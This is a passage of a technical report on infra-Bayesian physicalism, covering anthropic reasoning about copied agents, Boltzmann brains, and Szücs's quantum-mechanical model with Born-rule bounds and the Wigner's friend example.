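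An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, and a wrong guess by the adversary helps the agent. If the agent intends to follow c with a and the adversary guessed b, the agent gets the maximum reward at the second step. The worst case is therefore a correct guess, which makes s0 follow c with probability 2/3, as it should. In the first example, the adversary has nothing to guess but can still choose the time, so the hypothesis includes the shares 1/2, 2/3, 3/5 and so on, and it fits the average robot at every step.

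The construction also applies to the lottery, although Kosoy's post does not work through that case. A billion robots hold one ticket each, the winner becomes a trillion robots for ten seconds, and then the spare copies are deleted. After five seconds, about 99.9% of the robots remember winning. After fifteen seconds, one in a billion does. The hypothesis contains both distributions because the adversary may choose either time. This is close to Bostrom's answer, but the agent no longer has to combine the two figures in one probability distribution.

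### What Kosoy calculates and what Kosoy expects

The calculations show that the shares change over time and can depend on later actions. The claims about learning are less certain. If robots can learn a hypothesis of this kind, the average robot at a late enough time will have learned it, and the population's average reward will be close to the best that the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy relies on earlier work on Newcomb-like environments for the claim that such hypotheses can be learned, and thinks that ordinary Bayesian agents "most probably" cannot learn them. Kosoy also expects the guaranteed reward to equal the highest average that any policy could achieve, but says that this still needs checking.

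The penalty for a wrong guess may be too small, because Kosoy uses a maximum reward of 1 instead of an infinite one and the agent cares less about later rewards. An adversary might therefore guess wrongly about an action far in the future if that makes the early observations bad enough to be worth the penalty. The post includes no calculation of how much the adversary could gain this way.

A commenter objected that an ordinary model could handle the first example if each robot's memory were part of its state. One state would then be "remembers s0, s1, s1", and anyone could calculate the share of robots in it at each step. Kosoy answered that the robots already remember their histories and that the shares were never in doubt. With infinitely many states, any environment can be written in this form. The difficulty is that a robot inside the population needs a hypothesis about its own next observation.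 The commenter also asked about environments that erase memories. Kosoy agreed that these would need something like the proposed change, and said that this was a toy model with "selfish" rewards, which depend on the history of one robot picked at random. The commenter had been thinking of a different kind of reward and withdrew the objection.

### Counting methods as frames of reference

Picking a robot at random gives every robot equal weight, but Kosoy expects the same conclusions to hold under any fixed weighting. On this view, a theory of knowledge doesn't need a rule for counting minds. Each way of counting is a "frame of reference", and an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

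This looks impossible, because different weightings can make different actions best. Suppose the robots repeat c, a, c, a, and before each c they may take a bet that gains 1 if s0 follows and loses 1.5 if s1 follows. With equal weights, s0 follows two thirds of the time, and the bet gains 1/6 on average. If each of two new copies instead gets half the weight of the original, s0 follows half the time, and the bet loses 1/4 on average.

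But a robot that learns from experience can do well under both weightings. One such policy is to bet only if the robot remembers s0 following c more than 60% of the time. Most robots, counted equally, remember a figure near two thirds, so they bet and gain. The second weighting gives more weight to robots that remember a figure near one half, and they refuse. A large population contains both kinds of robot, and the same policy suits both. (The bet is an added example, but it fits Kosoy's remark that the average robot adapts to whichever sense of "average" one uses.) The policy only works when a choice comes up often enough for a record to build up. A robot offered the bet once, with no history, has to favour one weighting over the other.

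These frames are harder to reconcile with IBP. Although both views deny that there is one correct way to count minds, the 2020 model starts from a number of robots in each state, and action a produces two robots with the same memories. In IBP these two robots are one history, which has no definite number of copies according to Kosoy's thick-wires argument. Halving the weight of each copy also requires knowing when one robot has become two. The frames could still serve as weights that an agent chooses to put on different histories, without any assumption about how many robots share each history. They might then belong in the separate theory of Cartesian agents that Kosoy and Appel suggest, but neither has worked this out.

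IBP answers the trilemma by denying that identical copies add weight. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because each of the trillion copies could see a slightly different detail and forget it before they merge. Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss function also blocks this version in an ordinary lottery with a single draw, because the best-off of a trillion different winners is no better off than a single winner. Yudkowsky also worried about very large universes, where some copies of a mind may have false memories.

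### Which memories an agent answers for

An agent in IBP evaluates a policy by supposing that its program follows that policy. In the simplest version, the agent would suppose this for every possible history, so it would also have to account for copies of itself that someone had started with invented memories. Kosoy and Appel reject this version because an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory.

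To see why (the example is not theirs), suppose that on Monday the agent presses a button that lights a green lamp in universe A and a red lamp in universe B. The agent writes down the colour, and on Tuesday it chooses X or Y. In A, the loss is 0 for X and 1 for Y. In B, somebody starts a copy of the agent on Tuesday with a false memory of having seen and written down green. If that copy chooses X, the loss is 10.

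If the two universes are equally likely, the simple rule gives "choose X after green" an average loss of 5 and "choose Y after green" an average loss of 0.5. The agent will therefore choose Y and cannot use the experiment's result, even though the experiment worked perfectly and only agents in A ever really see green.

Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.5 limits the agent's responsibility. For a computational universe y and the set α that physics leaves open, the agent answers for a history h only if two conditions hold:

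- for each earlier history g contained in h, the agent's program returns the action that h records after g, in every computational universe in α;
- h is part of some complete life that is consistent with y, which means that the agent's computer has reported the outputs of programs correctly.

The upper condition requires the universe to have run every earlier step. In B the universe never ran the agent on "pressed the button, saw green", so the agent's policy doesn't constrain what the copy does on Tuesday. In the worst case, the copy chooses X and causes the loss of 10 under either policy. The averages become 5 for X and 5.5 for Y, and the agent chooses X.

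Kosoy described this to Filan as a requirement of continuity. The continuity is logical, so sleep or a general anaesthetic does not break it as long as the agent's history resumes where it stopped. The rule also excludes copies that remember doing something the agent would not have done. Kosoy and Appel build the same restriction into the selfish loss function, so a copy with false memories of a happy past does not count as a happy life.

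The rule checks whether each earlier step ran, but not where. If the simulator in B ran a copy through all of a false Monday, the agent would be responsible for that copy on Tuesday.

Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that what it requires of a policy depends only on histories that the policy could produce, not on histories that record actions it would never take. They hoped to justify the definition further by proving limits on an agent's loss, but had not proved any when they published the theory. Kosoy outlined one such limit to Filan, under which an agent that can find out by experiment which universe it is in, without incurring any loss, should do as well as one that knew from the start.

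### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance out of random motion, with memories of a life that never happened. According to *boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, some serious cosmological theories imply that the universe contains a great many Boltzmann brains that are duplicates of you. If so, it seems likely that you are one of them. But then your evidence for these theories was produced at random, and you have no reason to believe them.

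Yudkowsky thought that ignoring the number of copies leads to trouble in a large universe, because ordinary versions of you could not outweigh the duplicates by outnumbering them. Definition 1.5 deals with a brain that forms once, lasts a moment and vanishes. The universe never ran the earlier steps that the brain remembers, so the agent is not responsible for what the brain does.

But in a universe large enough to produce every possible brain, other brains form somewhere that match each of those earlier steps. The rule doesn't require the steps to happen in one place or in the right order, so it excludes no history that fits the agent's own choices. This follows from the definition, though Kosoy and Appel do not discuss it. For such a universe, the theory has to rely on their other argument, that a hypothesis on which everything happens anyway has little influence on the choice of policy.

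Other answers to the problem concern evidence. Wallace (2022) argues in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics* that the apparent evidence for theories of this kind does not support them. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) warn in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* that reasoning about the reliability of memory easily becomes circular, because arguments on both sides depend on assumptions about the past and the second law of thermodynamics. IBP avoids this circularity by building trust in memory into the way an agent compares policies. The agent can then plan without first proving that its memories are true, but no one can use this rule to find out whether they are a Boltzmann brain.

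## Quantum mechanics: which branches exist

If every quantum measurement creates copies of the observer, such copies can exist without uploaded minds or amnesia drugs. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state, a vector of length 1. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in the state 0, the state 1, or a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Between measurements, the state changes by unitary evolution, a smooth, reversible law that preserves superpositions. But a person who measures the qubit sees either 0 or 1, with probabilities |a|² and |b|² given by the Born rule. If unitary evolution also applies to the person, they should end up in a superposition of having seen 0 and having seen 1. Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on what happens during the measurement.

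### Three interpretations and Kosoy's complaints

In the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement collapses the state to the part that matches the result. Kosoy accepts that this gives a probability for every sequence of observations, but objects, in a later review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, that Copenhagen does not say how to calculate the expected value of things an agent may care about but never observe. The interpretation can also lead two observers to contradictory beliefs about the same system.

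The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, so both results happen, each in its own branch. Kosoy objects that it has no rule for the probability of an observation, and that its defenders simply declare some worlds more real than others. One could avoid such probabilities by having the agent maximise the expected value of some quantum observable (a measurable physical quantity). But an agent that began with no knowledge of quantum mechanics could not translate its values into an observable.

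In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, particles always have definite positions and the quantum state guides their motion. Observations must then depend on positions alone, which Kosoy thinks is probably false even for humans. The theory also needs a preferred frame of reference, contrary to special relativity. An odd consequence, according to Kosoy, is that the experiences of people moving fast relative to that frame might not count.

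### The lazy universe

In 2022 Kosoy sketched for Filan how IBP could do better. In this sketch, the universe measures every observable, and the results for each one follow the Born rule. Quantum mechanics gives no joint distribution for observables that cannot be measured together, such as position and momentum, so the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how their results are correlated. Because of the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the fewest computations run. Kosoy expected this to reproduce all the normal predictions with a single universe and one copy of everyone, except in experiments that put the observer in a superposition.

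Gergely Szücs worked out the details in 2024, and Kosoy contributed several of the core ideas. In the model, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts on it, and records each observation and action on a memory tape. The agent and environment evolve together by the smooth law, so the wavefunction never collapses. The computational universes in Γ are the agent's possible policies, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which policy is its own.

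A physical state in Φ lists one result for every observable of the agent and environment together. For each policy, the belief allows every joint distribution in which each observable separately obeys the Born rule. For example, if two observables each have two equally likely results, their results may always match, never match, or be independent. The bridge transform then gives a belief about which histories the universe runs the agent on. Since there are infinitely many observables, Szücs applies the transform to finite collections of them and keeps only what holds for every collection.

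### One qubit and two hands

Szücs tested two exact claims. One was that the ultraprobability of no copy seeing a given history equals the Copenhagen probability of not seeing it. The other was that the universe never has to run two copies with different histories. A single qubit refutes both. (The hands below are an added illustration of Szücs's example.)

Suppose the qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The agent looks at it and raises its left or right hand, and its policy is always to raise the left. By the Copenhagen rule, it fails to see 0 with probability 0.5. In IBP, no copy sees 0 only if physics leaves open what the agent would do on seeing 0. So α, the set of policies that physics leaves open, must also contain a policy of raising the right hand on 0. One such policy still raises the left hand on 1. The two policies lead to these states:

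- always left: (|0, left⟩ + |1, left⟩)/√2
- right on 0, left on 1: (|0, right⟩ + |1, left⟩)/√2

Reading the memory tape distinguishes the policies only when it records a 0, which happens half the time. If the tape were the only observable, the total variation distance between the two distributions would be 0.5, and the ultraprobability of no copy seeing 0 would also be 0.5, as the Copenhagen interpretation suggests. But other observables exist, including some that test for superpositions of different tape records. For two states with inner product c, the best measurement gives a distance of √(1 − |c|²). Here c = 1/2, so the distance is about 0.866, and at most 0.134 of the probability mass can leave open which of the two policies was followed.

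The remaining policy that raises the right hand on seeing 0 also raises it on seeing 1. Its state is orthogonal to that of "always left", so some measurement distinguishes the two with certainty, and this policy adds nothing. The ultraprobability that no copy sees 0 is therefore about 0.134, compared with 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation. The world contains more information about what the agent would do on seeing 0 than the agent's memory tape does.

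The same reasoning gives 0.134 for the result 1. A copy is missing only if 0 or 1 goes unseen, so the ultraprobability that at least one of the two copies is missing is at most 0.268. Under the one-copy claim, that ultraprobability would have to be 1. In this model, an ordinary measurement is therefore enough to produce two copies, contrary to what Kosoy expected in 2022. (The 0.268 bound was calculated for this report. Szücs uses one measurement with three results, which gives a looser bound of 0.5.)

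The failure may depend on the agent having so few actions. Szücs thinks the match with Copenhagen seems to hold in the limit of very many actions, and the one-copy claim might too, but has proved neither. More actions give α more ways to leave the agent's answer open, which raises the ultraprobability that no copy exists. If both claims hold in the limit, Kosoy's original picture could be nearly right for agents with as many possible actions as a human.

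### A bound that holds for every event

What Szücs did prove is a bound. Take any set of complete histories, and let p be the Copenhagen probability that the agent's history is one of them. The ultraprobability that no copy has any of these histories lies between

1 − √(2p − p²) and 1 − p.

Reading the memory tape alone gives the upper limit, and further observables can only lower the figure. For the lower limit, Szücs compares the agent's policy with another that differs only on the histories in question. The two resulting states share a part with squared length 1 − p and are orthogonal elsewhere, so their inner product is 1 − p, and the best measurement gives a distance of √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(2p − p²). The rest of the mass can go where α contains both policies, and Szücs shows that this assignment passes the bridge transform's test for all observables together. In the qubit example, the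 ultraprobability equals the lower limit.

| Copenhagen probability p | Lowest possible ultraprobability of no copy | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 0.9986 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The theorem matters most for long runs of observations. Suppose an agent measures 1,000 qubits, each in an equal superposition (an added example). By a standard inequality, the Copenhagen probability that the share of 1s falls outside the range 0.4 to 0.6 is less than 5 in a billion. The ultraprobability that no copy sees a share outside that range is therefore at least 0.9999. In ordinary many-worlds, by contrast, some observers certainly see 1,000 zeros, and defenders of that view have to explain why we should disregard them.

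The agreement with Copenhagen probabilities is looser for single rare events. If an event has a Copenhagen probability of one in a million, the theorem allows the probability that some copy sees it to be at least 0.0014, over a thousand times greater. Branches can also "disappear", in Szücs's description. The ultraprobability that no copy has a given partial history can be lower than the ultraprobability that no copy has any of its continuations. The belief then allows cases where the universe runs the agent up to some moment but not afterwards, which cannot happen under the Copenhagen rule.

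### Optimism about single gambles

A selfish agent in IBP takes on the loss of its best-off copy, so extra branches make it optimistic. Suppose that seeing 0 in the qubit example brings a loss of 0 and seeing 1 a loss of 1. The expected loss under Copenhagen is 0.5. In IBP the agent loses 1 only if no copy sees 0, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.134. Offered a certain loss of 0.3 instead, a Copenhagen agent would accept it, and the agent in IBP would prefer the gamble. (The offer is an added example, and it assumes the two-action model.)

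This difference may not shrink over time. If the first result fixes the loss at every later step, the ratio between the total losses under the two theories never changes. Szücs therefore assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other by following some policy. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the environment's state. Under these conditions, the lowest achievable loss per step is the same in both theories in the long run.

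The loss in IBP is never higher than the Copenhagen loss for the same policy. It could be much lower only if some copy were very lucky for a very long time. But if early bad luck can be repaired and good luck doesn't last, a total loss far below the best expected total has a tiny Copenhagen probability under any policy. The bound then makes it almost certain, in the worst case, that no such copy exists. Any policy that is optimal under Copenhagen is therefore close to optimal in IBP, and vice versa.

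The optimal policies still agree in the long run when the first observation traps the agent in one of several separate regions, because the agent should follow the best policy for its region. But the expected losses differ, because IBP gives more weight to regions with low losses. The policies are not guaranteed to agree on one-off choices between gambles, like the choice between the qubit and the certain loss.

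### Wigner's friend has to choose

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system. After the measurement, Wigner describes the laboratory as a superposition of "particle up, friend saw up" and "particle down, friend saw down". Wigner can test for this superposition and should find it with certainty. A friend who has seen "up" and believes the state has collapsed expects the test to succeed only half the time.

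Szücs turns this into a decision problem. The friend chooses an action after seeing the result, and the loss depends only on what Wigner then finds. Suppose, with some added numbers, that action A keeps the superposition intact and action B puts the laboratory beyond the reach of Wigner's test. The loss is 0 if Wigner finds the expected superposition, 10 if he finds the opposite one (with a minus sign between its two parts), and 1 for anything else.

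| | Always A | Always B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend who assumes collapse | 5 | 1 |
| Friend who reasons by IBP | 0 | 1 |

A friend who assumes collapse chooses B, because A seems to carry a 50% chance of losing 10. In IBP, if the friend always chooses A, the universe certainly runs Wigner on "found the superposition", so the friend chooses A.

A commenter on Kosoy's review replied that Wigner and the friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about what either of them measures, so Copenhagen remains consistent as a tool for predicting observations. That seems right, and a Copenhagen friend who knew about Wigner's test could put the collapse later and choose A. But the friend would then need some way to decide when the collapse happens, a question that doesn't arise in IBP. The example doesn't favour IBP over many-worlds or de Broglie–Bohm, which also have no collapse and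 also recommend A.

### Do only some branches exist?

In a review, Kosoy calls the work a milestone and drops the 2022 view that there is a single universe. Kosoy now says that copies in different branches can coexist, but that only some branches exist, "according to some well-defined probability distribution". If decoherence holds, so that branches no longer interfere with one another, any statistical test will in the limit confirm the Copenhagen probabilities for every copy. All agents also have consistent expectations when decoherence fails, although Kosoy says that this has not been fully formalised beyond the study of Wigner's friend.

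The claim that only some branches exist goes further than Szücs's theorem. IBP never rules a computation out, so the ultraprobability that a copy with a given history exists is always 1, even for a history of 1,000 zeros in a row. The agent's belief allows all the branches to exist, but it also allows many to be missing. An agent that plans for the worst case acts as if they are missing, because the monotonicity principle makes fewer copies the worse case. The claim therefore describes what the agent plans for, and doesn't follow from the theory as a fact about the world. The non-monotonic version of IBP can rule computations out, so it might support the claim, but Kosoy says the quantum results still need to be rechecked in that version.

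*Probability, Preclusion and Biological Evolution in Heisenberg-Picture Everett Quantum Mechanics* (2020) discusses a proposal to remove branches outright by deleting every component of the quantum state whose length is below a small threshold. Szücs's construction does not require choosing a threshold.

### Where the probabilities come from

Szücs acknowledges that the model assumes the Born rule. This weakens Kosoy's complaint that many-worlds has to copy its probabilities from Copenhagen. The commenter pointed out that the quantum state already supplies a measure through the Born rule, though it is less clear whether separate, decohered branches carry weights. Physicists and philosophers have also tried to derive the rule, and *Natural probability* (2024) mentions many derivations from symmetry. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders discusses a different rule that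 makes probability a relative frequency, which reaches the Born value if branching never ends, but finds the rule's dependence on cosmology troubling.

Like IBP, *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) builds the Born rule into a theory of choice. It treats measurements as acts with uncertain outcomes and puts the rule into the utilities of those acts, without needing precise probabilities. IBP adds an account of what the probabilities are about. It assumes the rule for physical quantities and derives limits on how likely the universe is to run an agent with a given history.

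Another commenter asked whether any mathematically precise interpretation could be given an infra-Bayesian form. Szücs, posting as Yegreg, agreed that one could start from a set of worlds and either plan for the worst of them, which ignores their amplitudes (the coefficients that fix their Born weights), or average over them with Born weights. But the expected loss would then depend on how one describes the worlds and which set of them one chooses. IBP avoids this by defining losses in terms of computations, which different physical descriptions can share. Szücs attributed this advantage to computationalism and not to infra-Bayesianism, so an opponent of computationalism has little reason to accept it. The commenter on Kosoy's review, who opposed computationalism, argued that a world made only of information can't explain conscious experience, because reading a wine label is not the same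 as drinking the wine.

### Bell's theorem and locality

Bell's theorem shows that no theory can reproduce the quantum predictions if measurements have single, definite results and no influence travels faster than light. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) uses Bell's assumption of definite outcomes in mapping how quantum mechanics departs from the classical picture. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that IBP was "absolutely not local", but that as far as Kosoy could tell it still respected special relativity, unlike de Broglie–Bohm. Kosoy was less definite in a reply to a comment on the later review, saying that IBP might be local in some sense because Bell's argument assumes ordinary probability distributions and a single world, and IBP has neither. But Kosoy saw no strong reason to think it was local.

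The construction also avoids a conflict with Bell's theorem in a way that neither of them mentions. "The spin of particle 1", "the spin of particle 2" and "both spins together" are three separate observables, and each obeys the Born rule. The belief doesn't constrain correlations between observables, so the result for both spins together need not match the two separate results. There is therefore always a list of results that obeys the Born rule for each observable separately. But the list may be inconsistent, so it is hard to read it as a description of how things are, even though Kosoy told Filan that every observable gets a particular value.

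### What the model puts in by hand

IBP is supposed to find the agent in a world described without any viewpoint, but Szücs's model divides the world into agent and environment from the start. It also builds the agent's policy into the law of evolution, runs for a finite number of steps, and includes no computations besides the policy. Szücs expects the time limit to be a technical convenience. Removing the division between agent and environment would be harder, because it would require a much richer Γ, with programs that calculate the predictions of quantum field theory, and what Szücs calls a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent arises within the physics so that the world comes to depend on its policy. Szücs suggests measuring how much the predicted world changes when the policy changes, and how contrived that dependence is, but has not formalised either idea.
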